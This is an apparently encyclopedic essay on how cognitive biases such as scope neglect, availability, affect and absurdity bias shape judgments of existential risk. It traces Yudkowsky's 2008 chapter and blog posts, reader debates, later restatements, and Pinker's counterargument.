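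If concern works this way, an increase from ten million deaths to a hundred million adds no more concern than an increase from ten deaths to a hundred. Yudkowsky quoted Albert Szent-Györgyi, the physiologist who discovered vitamin C, who said that he would risk his life for one suffering man but could not multiply that man's suffering by a hundred million. Yudkowsky thought that the human brain can't feel a thousand times the grief of one funeral, and he said that this limit applied to him too.

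Scope neglect affects how much people care about a risk, even when they estimate it correctly. A man may rightly believe that a pandemic has a 1 in 50 chance of killing a billion people, but feel little more about it than about one that would kill a million. Since he would still feel at least as much, scope neglect can't explain why people would do *less* about extinction than about a famine. Extinction would also have to call up a weaker picture, and it may well do so. A famine appeal can show a hungry child, but it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for the death of everybody. Bostrom's point that existential risks have no visible victims explains this weaker response better than the bird survey does.

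### Are the surveys at fault?

The main objection to studies like these is that badly designed surveys produce the flat answers. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Richard Carson (1997) accepted that scope neglect sometimes occurs but argued that researchers can generally avoid it. People given a vague description fill in the missing details themselves, and may doubt that a very large programme would ever happen. Carson listed more than 30 studies in which separate groups valued different amounts of the same thing and offered significantly more for the larger amount. One was about preventing different numbers of deaths in car accidents.

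Carson had several complaints about the bird survey. People filled in the questionnaires by themselves in a shopping mall, which did not encourage close attention. The questionnaires also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so anyone who went by the percentages would have seen almost no difference between 2,000 birds and 20,000. The median offer was $25 in all three groups, and a few very large offers affected the averages. Even so, he thought the survey should probably count as evidence for scope neglect.

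David Schkade and John Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people, who thought aloud while they answered. Carson reanalysed the results:

| Birds saved | Average offer, all answers | Without the two highest answers | Without the six highest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $84 | $54 | $38 |
| 20,000 | $62 | $62 | $45 |
| 200,000 | $122 | $88 | $61 |

Once he left out the extreme answers, people offered more for more birds, but the increase was still small. In the last column, the average offer rose by less than 60 per cent for a hundred times as many birds.

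Critics of the surveys can therefore reply that payments rise with scope, but not enough. In 1993 an expert panel on contingent valuation said that "inadequate responsiveness" to scope would make a survey unreliable, and the argument later turned to what counts as adequate. Desvousges and two colleagues proposed criteria in 2012, and Chapman, Bishop and colleagues responded to them in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016). Carson had argued that economic theory implies only that people should not pay less for more, not how much more they should pay. The two sides could even use similar evidence. Carson's list of studies in which people responded to scope included a 1986 study of drinking-water risk he had also done with Mitchell. Yudkowsky cited the pair's later figures as an example of scope neglect.

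The size of the increase in people's responses as the numbers grow matters more to the argument about catastrophe than whether there is any increase. Yudkowsky could give up the claim that people ignore numbers and still say that they respond to them far too weakly. But personal payments are a poor measure of this. Someone who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds would have to pay $8,000 to save 200,000 at the same rate, and most people don't have that much to spend on birds. They may also reasonably think that others should pay their share. It would be better to ask how a government should divide a fixed sum between two programmes of different sizes, because the answer would not depend on what the respondent can afford.

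People may do better when they compare amounts. According to Carson, people who value several amounts of something in one interview almost always offer more for the larger ones. Critics suspect that they are only trying to look consistent. He answers with a survey about Mono Lake in California, in which people valued the first two rises in the water level highly and the third very little. The third rise would have toppled many of the lake's famous limestone towers, so people had evidently paid attention to what they were valuing. If comparison helps this much, scope neglect should be worse when people hear about one danger by itself, as in a news report, than when an office has to choose between dangers.

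### Ten reasons for doing nothing

Near the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky gives ten possible reasons, apart from bystander apathy, why more people aren't doing something about existential risks. The last column of the table applies the distinction between probability, concern and action, which he does not use in his list.

| Why people may not act | Related idea in the chapter | What it mainly affects |
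|---|---|---|
| They are overconfident and too optimistic | Overconfidence | Probability |
| They consider only very specific futures | Conjunction fallacy | Probability |
| They can't recall a past extinction | Availability | Probability |
| They think the past was predictable, so they expect few surprises | Hindsight bias | Probability |
| They don't realise how hard it is to prepare without hindsight | Hindsight bias | Action |
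| They prefer charitable projects that are likely to succeed, and neglect the stakes | Close to scope neglect | Concern and action |
| They treat good news about a technology's benefits as good news about its risks | Affect | Probability |
| Films in which somebody saves the world have influenced them | Anchoring and availability | Probability |
| They find moral satisfaction more easily by giving to other charities | A rival explanation of scope neglect | Action |
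| They dislike the idea of extinction and look harder for arguments against it | Confirmation bias | Probability |

Availability and affect each clearly account for one reason, and availability also plays a part in the reason about films. Yudkowsky does not rank the reasons or estimate how much each contributes, and nearly all of them begin with "may". Scope neglect has its own section in the chapter but is not named in the list. The question was about what people do, but seven of the ten reasons work by lowering people's estimates of probability.

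For that part of the question, he turns to bystander apathy, which comes from social psychology rather than the heuristics-and-biases programme. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke entered a room from under a door. People who were alone reported it 75 per cent of the time. In groups of three, someone reported it only 38 per cent of the time, although the figure would have been 98 per cent if each person had independently had a 75 per cent chance of acting. A person who sat with two of the experimenters' helpers, who deliberately ignored the smoke, reported it 10 per cent of the time.

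Psychologists usually give two explanations for why people in groups fail to act in an emergency. Each person feels less responsible and hopes that somebody else will deal with the problem. People are also unsure whether there is an emergency, so they look to the others, who are doing the same while trying to appear calm. Yudkowsky suggests that anyone who asks why nobody is acting on an existential risk is also looking to others to judge the danger, and that this may be why nobody is acting.

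This explanation doesn't depend on availability or affect, because a person can estimate the risk correctly and still wait for others to act. It also suggests a remedy. Yudkowsky cites the psychologist Robert Cialdini's advice to ask one particular bystander for help in an emergency. By analogy, asking a particular agency to deal with a particular risk should achieve more than warning humanity in general.

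But other people's calm is sometimes good evidence. The helpers in the smoky room were acting, so their calm was not evidence that the room was safe. An astronomer who has calculated an asteroid's orbit and is not worried gives everybody else a reason to relax. Bystander apathy explains inaction over a real danger only if the calm people have not looked into it, or have looked and are each leaving the work to somebody else. The experiments also lasted minutes, while people who hear about an existential risk have years to read about it.

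### Yudkowsky's cautions

Right after the list, Yudkowsky warns readers against arguing about other people's psychology. He thinks any disturbing idea, even a true one, will resemble some known error, so someone who knows enough biases can always find one in an argument she dislikes. Earlier in the chapter he cites experiments by Taber and Lodge in which people who knew more about politics were more prone to biased reasoning, because they had more ammunition against unwelcome arguments. He tells readers that if they use his chapter in this way, it will have harmed them.

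In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the journalist Joel Garreau seemed to think it more mature to expect a machine's intelligence to grow slowly than very fast. Yudkowsky replied that the speed is a technical question, which nobody can answer by judging how sophisticated a prediction sounds. By 2008 he also considered one of his own forecasts "complete gibberish". He had once given a 90 per cent chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year.

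He argued that the study of biases is harder to abuse than psychoanalysis. A critic who accuses a forecaster of the conjunction fallacy has to list the details that make the forecast unlikely, which brings the discussion back to facts. This argument is much weaker for availability and affect. A critic who says that people dismiss engineered viruses because they can't remember one gives no information about the viruses. If an enthusiast is told that he underestimates the risk of AI because he likes AI, he can reply that his opponent exaggerates the risk because she dislikes AI, and neither accusation helps anyone find out how large the risk is.

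In his conclusion, Yudkowsky described a different kind of difficulty, based on what he called anecdotal observation. He had noticed that disasters much larger than the worst in written history, which killed tens of millions of people, seem to trigger a "different mode of thinking". People who would never hurt a child would hear about an existential risk and remark that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He thought this was because people react to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. "The extinction of humanity" is a phrase from novels and philosophy books, and it does not make people think of their own families, who would be among the dead.

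If the observation is correct, it weakens the rest of the chapter's case, because the studies of floods, food preservatives and oil ponds are useful only if people think about extinction in roughly the way they think about smaller harms. Yudkowsky did not expect the importance of extinction to make people reason about it more carefully. He pointed out that rewards rarely remove a bias, even when experimenters in China offered the equivalent of three months' salary, because people who make these mistakes don't know how to do better.

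The idea that people think differently about enormous disasters also conflicts with scope neglect, in which concern keeps growing with the number of deaths, but very slowly. If people do switch to a different mode of thinking, their concern may fall, so that the death of everyone troubles them less than the death of ten million. Researchers could test this by asking separate groups how much a government should spend to prevent a million deaths, ten million, a billion, or the death of everyone. No such experiments existed in 2008, as Yudkowsky acknowledged.

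## The rationalist blog posts of 2007 and 2008

Yudkowsky's drafts had circulated for about nine months when he began describing the same experiments in short posts on Overcoming Bias. He wrote about reasoning in general, using examples such as reactors, floods and jelly beans, and left readers to apply the lessons to human extinction.

### Counting one fact twice

In the first of these posts, *The Scales of Justice, the Notebook of Rationality* (13 March), Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people keep score in debates as if every fact were a point for one side and against the other. He imagined a nuclear reactor that produces less waste than its competitors but is more likely to melt down. The first fact is a reason to build it and the second a reason not to, but nobody can infer the likelihood of a meltdown from the amount of waste. He cited Finucane and colleagues for the claim that people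 rate a meltdown as less likely when they hear that a design produces less waste.

Yudkowsky extended the finding of Finucane and colleagues to a kind of case they did not test. Their students read about the risks or the benefits of nuclear power and rated its overall risk and benefit, whereas his example involved two risks, waste and meltdowns. The extension is plausible, since a good feeling about a reactor should affect every judgement of it.

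Hal Finney, a reader, objected that people often have to decide whether to build something, and so must combine all the considerations into one total. Yudkowsky replied that the affect heuristic makes people count the same fact twice. Suppose a town council gives a reactor 3 points for producing little waste and takes off 4 for its cost. The total is −1, so the council should reject it. If the good news about waste also leads the council to add 2 points for safety, the total becomes +1 and the council approves the reactor. Finney was right that a decision needs a total, but errors in the separate judgements carry over into it.

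Another reader, Nic Smith, thought it might be sensible to infer that a reactor that produces less waste is also safer. A computer with a faster processor usually has more memory too, because it is newer, and a cleaner reactor may be safer for the same reason. Years later a commenter pointed out that this reasoning fails once people know that two reactors date from the same year, since the designers of the cleaner one may have given up some safety to reduce waste. Smith's point is a fair objection to calling every such inference an error.

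A later critic of the study noted that "beneficial" can mean "worth having, all things considered". Someone who reads the word that way should rate a technology as more beneficial when she learns that it is safer. Finucane and colleagues had worried that people might subtract risk from benefit in a similar way, and their experiment with persuasive texts can't rule this out.

### Why forecasts sound absurd

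In September 2007 Yudkowsky turned to the future. Hanson had recently asked in *What Evidence Ease of Imagination?* whether people overestimate or underestimate scenarios that are easy to imagine. Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, is about scenarios that people reject on first hearing. He suggested that people judge an event less probable the more it violates their sense of what is typical. This rule usually works, since eggs don't unscramble themselves and water doesn't flow uphill, but it becomes a bias when people apply it where it fails.

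Anyone who knows the physics can calculate that a helium balloon will rise, and that calculation should count for more than the oddity of an object falling upwards. People may also reject research because its conclusion sounds silly. Yudkowsky's example was the claim that extra spending on medicine has no net effect on health, which conflicts with the common belief that medicine cures people. He thought that judging claims by how absurd they sound failed most badly for forecasts several decades ahead, because what counts as normal changes too much in fifty years.

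His historical example was the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, who was accused of fraud in 1913. De Forest had told investors that it would be possible to send the human voice across the Atlantic before many years, which his accusers called absurd. His prediction was right, but he was also selling shares, which gave people a separate reason to be suspicious. Yudkowsky suspected that people are quicker to cry "absurd" when they think somebody may be cheating them. A stranger who reports seeing a little blue man is merely odd, but he becomes a threat if he wants your wallet so that the little blue man can bring you gold.

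Absurdity bias, unlike a lack of remembered examples, explains why people who can recall plenty of machine uprisings from films may still dismiss the danger. Thinking machines seem as unnatural to them as a talking snake. A flood higher than any on record is hard to remember but doesn't sound ridiculous. Absurdity bias should therefore matter more for artificial intelligence and nanotechnology than for pandemics or nuclear war. It should also make people dismiss wonderful forecasts as readily as terrible ones.

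Yudkowsky cited no experiment for any of this and relied instead on the historical record. He made the very strong claim that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic had done "worse than maximum entropy", meaning that people would have done better to say "I don't know" and treat every possibility as equally likely.

One commenter objected that the absurd things that came true are a selected sample, because nobody remembers the thousands of absurd predictions that failed. The commenter recalled a list of forecasts from 1900, perhaps half of which had turned out right or nearly right, and thought a sense of the absurd was "a fair bit better than maximum entropy".

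The reply was that calling something absurd is a very strong bet against it. Suppose "absurd" means a probability of 1 per cent, and that one in ten such predictions comes true. A forecaster who gives each prediction 1 per cent loses far more on the one that comes true than she gains on the other nine. The table compares her with forecasters who give each prediction 10 or 50 per cent. Each figure is the probability that a forecaster gave to the combined outcome of ten independent predictions, so higher is better.

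| Chance given to each prediction | One of the ten comes true | Two of the ten come true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% ("absurd") | 0.91% | 0.009% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 0.43% |
| 50% ("I don't know") | 0.10% | 0.10% |

If one prediction in ten comes true, the scoffer does about four times worse than the person who says 10 per cent, but about nine times better than the person who says 50 per cent. The reply therefore shows that scoffers are overconfident, but doesn't support Yudkowsky's stronger claim that they would do better to plead ignorance. That claim holds only if more than about 15 per cent of the "absurd" predictions come true, and he didn't count how many did. It also depends on what the possibilities are, because somebody who spreads her probability evenly over a thousand futures gives each very little.

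The commenter later separated two meanings of "absurd", which can describe a forecast that seems strange on its surface or one that has almost no chance of being true. The commenter agreed that surface strangeness can never justify near-certainty about the distant future, but still thought it was some evidence against a forecast. This seems the best position in the exchange, because it preserves Yudkowsky's useful warning against dismissing AI risk in a sentence and still allows people to start out sceptical.

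Yudkowsky thought that physical laws limited what could happen in the future. He wrote that no event of the twentieth century had violated the conservation of energy, which scientists already knew in 1850. A reader objected that nuclear reactions do violate the law as people understood it in 1850, and that physicists saved it by revising it to count mass as a form of energy.

On 7 September Yudkowsky applied the idea of a perceived upper bound to technology. According to the LessWrong wiki's summary of *Why is the Future So Absurd?*, availability makes it hard to imagine changes larger than those people have already seen, or several changes at once. If 20 strange developments each have an independent 10 per cent chance of happening by 2100, a forecaster who bets against all of them will usually win each bet, but the chance that none happens is only 12 per cent. People can therefore be right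 to doubt each strange forecast and still expect a future that is far too ordinary.

### From "may" to "probability zero"

The day before, Yudkowsky had posted a short essay with the same title as Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 paper. Much of Yudkowsky's *Availability* comes from the chapter, including the passages on causes of death, newspapers, floods and dams. In the chapter, risks of extinction "may tend to be underestimated". The post is more strongly worded, saying that people don't recall events that have never happened, which are "hence deemed to have probability zero". But it uses floods as its example and never mentions extinction. It ends by remarking that memory is not always a good guide to past probabilities, "let alone" to future ones.

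Taken literally, the claim about zero goes beyond the evidence. The students in Oregon estimated that smallpox killed dozens of people a year in the United States when it was killing nobody there. A family that refuses flood insurance may think a flood is unlikely rather than impossible. Perhaps Yudkowsky meant that people neglect precautions as if the probability were zero, not that they estimate it at zero. The insurance figures fit that reading better.

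He also attributed absurdity bias to availability here, although he had just described the bias as the mirror image of judging by resemblance. The two explanations call for different remedies. A working example should help if people dismiss thinking machines because they can't recall any, but if such machines violate their idea of what a machine is, they may insist that the example isn't really thinking.

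The post explains more fully than the chapter why memory is a biased sample. Yudkowsky argued that our ancestors saw most things themselves or heard about them from someone who had, while a story on the internet may have passed through six bloggers, each of whom chose what to repeat. As a result, people hear about Bill Gates far more often than about the 19 per cent of humanity who then lived on less than a dollar a day. He granted that the newspaper study could not settle whether coverage shapes memory or the reverse, but thought there was an availability bias either way.

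### What readers said about deaths and dams

Hanson was surprised to learn that dams increase the average yearly damage from floods. In a comment on the post, he asked how this works and whether weaker precautions make the largest floods worse. More than a decade later another reader, Jacopo Baima, answered that people build more on the protected land, and that the gains may well exceed the extra damage. He thought the main reason to doubt this was that owners who expect subsidised insurance or government aid after a flood will build too much in dangerous places, even if they remember every flood perfectly.

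A reader called Pseudonymous asked how homeowners were supposed to know that their flood insurance was a bargain. The writer Gwern later replied that officials had redrawn the flood maps in his area and raised the subsidised premiums, and that the affected households had enlisted senators to get the increases reversed. Nothing he read suggested that they knew they were already paying less than the fair price. This is only an anecdote, but it supports a different explanation of why people don't buy flood insurance, which is that they refuse it if they think the price is a rip-off, however severe they expect the flooding to be.

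Other readers defended the students who thought that accidents kill about as many people as disease. Joshua Fox suggested that many deaths from disease late in life should count as deaths from old age. Zubon looked up the American figures for 2003 and found that accidents were the leading cause of death up to the age of 34. They were still the largest single cause between 35 and 44, though cancer and heart disease together killed more people. Causes of death also vary by place. A reader who spent most of each year sailing in the Bahamas reported that homicide there was about 15 times as common as suicide.

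The students were still wrong, because the instructions told them to consider "children, adults, everyone" in the United States, as a commenter who consulted the 1978 paper pointed out. But Zubon's figures support the idea that they were thinking of people their own age. This is still the availability heuristic, but it doesn't require sensational newspapers or a preference for vivid deaths.

In a reply that bears on the chapter's complaint about journalists who cite *The Terminator*, a reader called Constant argued that a film title can be a quick way to refer to a complicated scenario, such as machines subjugating people, without being evidence for it. If so, the references are weaker evidence of how journalists judge probability than Yudkowsky thought.

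### Affect without AI, and then with it

Yudkowsky's November 2007 post *The Affect Heuristic* includes the airport experiment, Finucane and colleagues' findings on nuclear power, and Ganzach's study of stocks. It replaces the chapter's passage on how Yudkowsky came to fear AI with three more experiments, so readers saw the evidence without the application that mattered most to him.

Christopher Hsee and Howard Kunreuther asked people to imagine shipping an antique clock, with insurance that would pay $100 if it got lost. People offered more than twice as much for the same insurance when the clock was a childhood gift from their grandparents as when they had no special feeling for it. Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein offered people a dollar for drawing a red jelly bean. Many preferred to draw from a bowl with 7 red beans in 100, though a bowl with 1 in 10 gave them a better chance.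 Kimihiko Yamagishi found that people thought a disease that killed 1,286 people out of every 10,000 was more dangerous than one that was 24.14 per cent likely to be fatal, though the second rate is almost twice the first.

Readers questioned the disease example. Yudkowsky's wording could mean that the first disease kills 1,286 of every 10,000 people in the population, while the second kills 24.14 per cent of those who catch it. If only one person in ten catches the second disease, it kills about 2.4 per cent of the population, and the first disease really is worse. Another reader defended Ganzach's analysts, arguing that high returns go with high risks only when well-informed traders have set the price, so an analyst might reasonably expect both a high return and a low risk from a stock that almost nobody understands.

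It is unclear what these experiments imply about extinction. In Yamagishi's study, a count of bodies moved people more than a percentage did, while in the airport study the percentage had the stronger effect. Yudkowsky could explain both results by feeling, since a thousand corpses are easy to picture. But extinction would kill billions of people and 100 per cent of humanity, the top of the scale. Both figures should produce strong feelings, so the affect heuristic gives no reason to expect neglect.

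Several commenters concluded that most people are stupid. Yudkowsky replied that he had not meant that, and that probability is a harder idea than it looks. Another commenter, who had read the draft chapter on his website, called it "a great read" and recalled its repeated warnings that the biases also affect people who know about them.

Yudkowsky returned to AI a year later, in *Failure By Affective Analogy* (18 November 2008). He criticized AI researchers who recommend a design by comparing it to something people like. They might say that neural networks are decentralized, just like democracies. He argued that enough pleasant words of this kind make a design seem capable of general intelligence even when nobody can explain how it would produce it. He had seen people reason about safety in the same way. They proposed to give a machine the properties of democracy, love and apple pie, and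 assumed that it would then be friendly.

In the chapter, affect leads people with little information to worry too little about a technology they like. The post applies this idea to the people who build the technology, whose mistakes are likely to matter more. Yudkowsky cited no study of such people. The nearest evidence is the survey of toxicologists, whose judgments of risk were still linked to their feelings despite their expertise.

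He also used affect to explain why some people expected AI later than they should have. In his account, futurists who grew up with the failed early promises of AI came to feel negatively about it, and so they put it a hundred years away. This may be true of some of them, but a long record of failure is also a reasonable ground for expecting slow progress. Someone who hears only the forecast cannot tell whether it came from that record or from a negative feeling about AI.

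Yudkowsky's remedy was to demand that people explain how a design will work before they expect anything good from it. If he did not *know* that his own AI design would work, he wrote, it wouldn't. As a rule about capability, this has held up poorly, since neural networks later became the basis of the most powerful AI systems even though their builders could only partly explain how they worked. Comparing them to democracy was still a bad argument. The demand is easier to defend for safety, where he set the higher standard, because a builder who hopes that a machine will be friendly may not get a second try.

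### How the studies became common knowledge

In 2011 and 2012, LessWrong readers worked through Yudkowsky's essays again in order in a series of reruns, a self-described "community-driven effort". They reached the post on absurdity in August 2011, the one on affect that November and the one on affective analogy in October 2012.

*Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, an edited collection of the essays, appeared as an ebook in 2015. Its first part, *Predictably Wrong*, starts with cognitive bias and includes the post on availability, so new readers came across the post's examples of death estimates and floods within the first few essays. A LessWrong group read the book together that year, summarizing each essay and holding a discussion about every two weeks. In *Rationality Reading Group*, one member wrote that availability was the only bias in the opening part that they had not already found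 intuitive, and planned to reread the essay. The group was scheduled to reach the part that covers the affect heuristic in late September. A reading group at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, linked to the availability essay in its announcement for 30 June 2026.

Some of this reading was done by people who worked on AI risk. By 2013 Yudkowsky's institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its list of recommended courses included an anthology on heuristics and biases. A LessWrong member discussed the anthology that September in *Book Review*. In April 2023 a LessWrong post on why people disagree about existential risk from machine learning linked to the essay on absurdity. Outside this group, an article in the magazine GOOD used "absurdity bias" to explain why people dismiss ideas about future AI. Its other example was that millions of Americans reject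 evolution, but religious belief is at least as likely a reason for that.

These records show that the posts stayed in circulation, but not how many people read them or changed their minds. Readers also seem to have remembered the idea of the bias better than the evidence for it. The Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems safe, hosts a set of summaries of the book under the title *Rationality*. The entry on availability explains that some evidence is easier to remember or find, but leaves out the evidence about causes of death, newspapers and floods.

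## Later reuse and reversal of the argument, 2009 to 2026

Writers outside the rationalist blogs also took up the claim that people underrate the risk of extinction because nobody remembers one. They included philosophers, lawyers and a writer who proposed a plan for reforming the American federal government. From 2018, critics of alarm about AI used the same availability heuristic to argue that people overrate such dangers.

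### Restatements of the claim

Bostrom returned to existential risk in 2013, in an article arguing that preventing it should be a global priority. He mentioned that psychological factors make it hard to think clearly about the end of humanity, and referred readers in a note to Yudkowsky's chapter for the research. He gave more space to causes of neglect that involve no misjudgement. For example, future people would gladly pay the present generation to protect them, but they have no way to do so.

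Bostrom made one psychological claim of his own, that people's insensitivity to numbers was "likely to be especially pronounced" when the numbers were very large. He supported it by quoting Yudkowsky's remark that extinction seems to trigger a different mode of thinking. Yudkowsky had called this an anecdotal observation in 2008, but Bostrom left out that label, so his readers could easily take the remark for a research finding.

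Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, named the argument from memory the "unavailability heuristic" and used the term in a 2016 article on what he called the tragedy of the uncommons. In a tragedy of the commons, people ruin something they share, such as a fishery, because each of them gains by taking more. But they can see the fish disappearing and agree on limits. They have no such chance with a catastrophe too rare to learn from. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a description of a lecture by Wiener from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, says he attributed neglect to the unavailability heuristic, "mass numbing" and "underdeterrence".

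Wiener and Hamilton (2025), in *Interplanetary Risk Regulation*, explain three causes of the neglect. Extreme catastrophes have happened too seldom for people to learn how to assess them. Deaths on such a scale numb compassion. Companies have less reason to be careful, because nobody can sue them afterwards if the disaster also destroys the courts. These causes correspond fairly well to a misjudged probability, too little concern and too little action, which Yudkowsky's 2008 list mixed together.

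Wiener and Hamilton think people misjudge unprecedented benefits in a similar way, as they should if the cause is a lack of remembered examples. Someone who readily believes in cities on Mars must have some other reason for dismissing extinction.

Wiener also predicted that experts would worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, whereas the public is often more worried about familiar risks. A survey that found this gap would not show which group was right, because experts on a catastrophe have spent years imagining it.

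In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote that judging by remembered examples lets people ignore even large and growing risks. He also argued that the main problem is that people underestimate the risks. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, hardly anyone would object to building something to deflect it, which suggests that people value humanity's survival but doubt that it is in danger. The argument is sensible, but an approaching asteroid also has a known arrival date and an obvious remedy. Someone who believed that engineered viruses posed an equal risk might still do nothing because she couldn't tell what would help.

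Ord's most memorable evidence showed how little governments spend on prevention, but not what anybody believes about the risks. The world spent about $60 billion on ice cream in 2018, more than it spends each year on preventing existential catastrophe. The office that supports the treaty against biological weapons had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, half of what it costs to run an average McDonald's restaurant.

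In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) proposed that American agencies report every year on the catastrophic risks related to their work. He wrote that psychologists point to the tendency to ignore small probabilities and events people have not experienced. These are separate problems, since a person who ignores small probabilities may have estimated the risk correctly and then treated it as zero, as the Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to do. Phillips-Robins also listed free-riding and voters' short horizons, and thought each explanation probably had some merit. His proposal did not depend on which was right, because a compulsory report would make officials look at a risk whatever had stopped them before.

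In *People neglect small probability events*, a LessWrong member urged people who warn about AI to give more attention to the tendency to round small probabilities down to zero. The post cites an experiment on the Petersburg gamble, in which the prize doubles each time a coin toss continues the game. The average prize is infinite, yet people will pay only a little to play. One explanation is that they treat very long games as impossible. This could explain why people ignore a danger they consider extremely unlikely, but not why they consider it unlikely.

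| Writer | Claim | What people get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Risks of extinction "may tend to be underestimated" | Probability |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Insensitivity to numbers is probably worst when the numbers are very large | Concern |
| Ord, 2020 | Judging by remembered examples lets people ignore large and growing risks | Probability |
| Phillips-Robins, 2022 | People tend to ignore events they have not experienced | Probability or action |
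| Wiener and Hamilton, 2025 | People often misperceive and mismanage extreme risks | Probability, concern and action |

Yudkowsky's cautious claim became stronger in later retellings, though unevenly. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019), based on the work of the journalist Bryan Walsh, lists availability among tendencies that "cause us" to ignore or play down these dangers. A reader's summary of the 2008 chapter for the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good as efficiently as possible, keeps a "might" but describes a failure to prepare, whereas Yudkowsky had described an underestimate.

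None of these writers reported an experiment in which people gave lower estimates of extinction risk because they could recall no example. Bostrom referred back to Yudkowsky, and Wiener and Hamilton's note on the subject cites only Wiener's own article. Since 2008, the number of people repeating the inference has grown more than the evidence for it, so a count of publications would overstate the evidence.

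LessWrong's reference page *Availability Heuristic* gives the more common lesson that news reports make dramatic tragedies seem more frequent than duller but more threatening risks. It doesn't mention extinction, and a reader who knew only this page would expect people to overestimate the risk of catastrophes.

### Pinker's case that people overestimate

In an essay adapted from *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued that people are bad at judging small probabilities and play out scenarios in their minds instead. If they can picture a robot uprising as easily as a nuclear war, they may worry about both equally. Each additional disaster they can picture also raises their estimate of the chance that something terrible will happen. Myth and fiction have given them many to picture, including Pandora's box, Frankenstein's monster and more than 250 films about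 the end of the world.

Statistics can eventually correct the error for ordinary dangers, but nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the extinctions. Pinker therefore thinks that a stated probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 only reflects how confident the speaker feels, and that availability and a bias towards the negative inflate this feeling. Commentators also have an incentive to exaggerate, because people tend to regard someone who predicts disaster as serious and responsible, and someone with a measured view as naive.

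Pinker names no experiments on this point in the essay, but good evidence supports part of it. For example, the professional forecasters in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment thought a break in diplomatic relations was more likely when the question also mentioned an invasion of Poland. Yudkowsky cited no comparable experiment in which a lack of memories lowered people's estimates of how likely an unprecedented event was. The experiments in Yudkowsky's chapter arguably support Pinker's conclusion better than his own.

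Pinker's main historical example is the millennium bug, on which he says the world spent $100 billion. He argues against crediting the repairs with preventing a disaster, because many countries and small businesses did nothing and had no problems either. This is reasonable evidence that experts can raise a false alarm. But the example is also vivid and easy to remember, so anyone who dismisses a new danger because it reminds them of the millennium bug is using the availability heuristic too.

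His reasons for dismissing the danger from AI do not depend on psychology. In another extract from the book, Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, he argued that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and does not bring a desire to dominate. He pointed out that jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody expects them to seize cattle. He also thought that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would test it before giving it control. If these arguments hold, availability may explain why others are afraid. Otherwise, films may have led people to a roughly correct fear without giving them a good reason for it.

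Parts of that extract have aged badly. Pinker knew of no project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person, although OpenAI and DeepMind were already pursuing it. His confidence that the fear was exaggerated also rested partly on the weaknesses of AI systems at the time, such as game-playing programs that failed when the scoring rules changed slightly. The psychological argument does not depend on those weaknesses.

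Pinker worried that false alarms can be catastrophic. He blamed the nuclear arms race of the 1960s on fear of a mythical "missile gap", and said that fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped justify the invasion of 2003. He also argued that people can't worry about everything, so exotic threats may distract them from climate change and nuclear war. Bostrom had already warned in 2013 that people could use speculative risks to excuse aggression. He also suggested in a note that anyone who came to worry more about extinction should worry less about smaller disasters.

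Pinker also feared that people who expect doom will give up trying to prevent it. He cited a 2013 survey in which most of those who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that they should concentrate on looking after themselves and their loved ones. The survey doesn't establish that the first belief causes the second. But if expecting doom does have that effect, people can overestimate a danger and still do too little about it, so their inaction wouldn't show that they think the danger is small.

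Émile Torres, a philosopher who had admired Pinker's earlier work, replied at length in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*, accusing Pinker of misrepresenting ideas, choosing data selectively and misquoting sources. In the second part, Torres called Pinker's phrase "drumbeat of doom" misleading. These serious charges concern how Pinker treated other writers, and they don't settle whether vivid stories raise people's estimates of risk.

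Others have pointed to the poor record of earlier warnings. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls fear of AI "the latest in a series of panics" and treats them all as mistaken. Its examples include a 1964 announcement that the world had entered an age of famine, and warnings in the early 1970s that the planet, which now supports eight billion people, could not support four billion.

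Those forecasts failed, but by Ćirković's reasoning about survivors, every past warning of extinction will look like a false alarm, however large the risk was. Warnings about smaller catastrophes are a fairer test, and people who warned of a pandemic before 2020 were right. In 2022, Phillips-Robins put the deaths from Covid-19 at 22 million and attributed them to neglect.

*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to relying on the number of experts who believe in the danger, because experts have the same biases as everyone else. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to experts who are not worried. Pinker had reassured readers that most AI experts were in this second group.

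### Availability cascades

Pinker's argument is mostly about what happens in one person's mind. Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran had described in 1999 how a whole society can become alarmed. Their paper, *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, defines an availability cascade as a self-reinforcing process in which people express a belief, public discussion makes the belief easier to bring to mind, and it therefore seems more plausible, which leads more people to express it.

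A belief spreads because some people assume that those who already hold it know something, while others repeat it to avoid disapproval, whatever they privately think. Availability also strengthens the belief, because someone who has heard about a danger 50 times this month can recall it easily, even if all 50 reports come from one incident.

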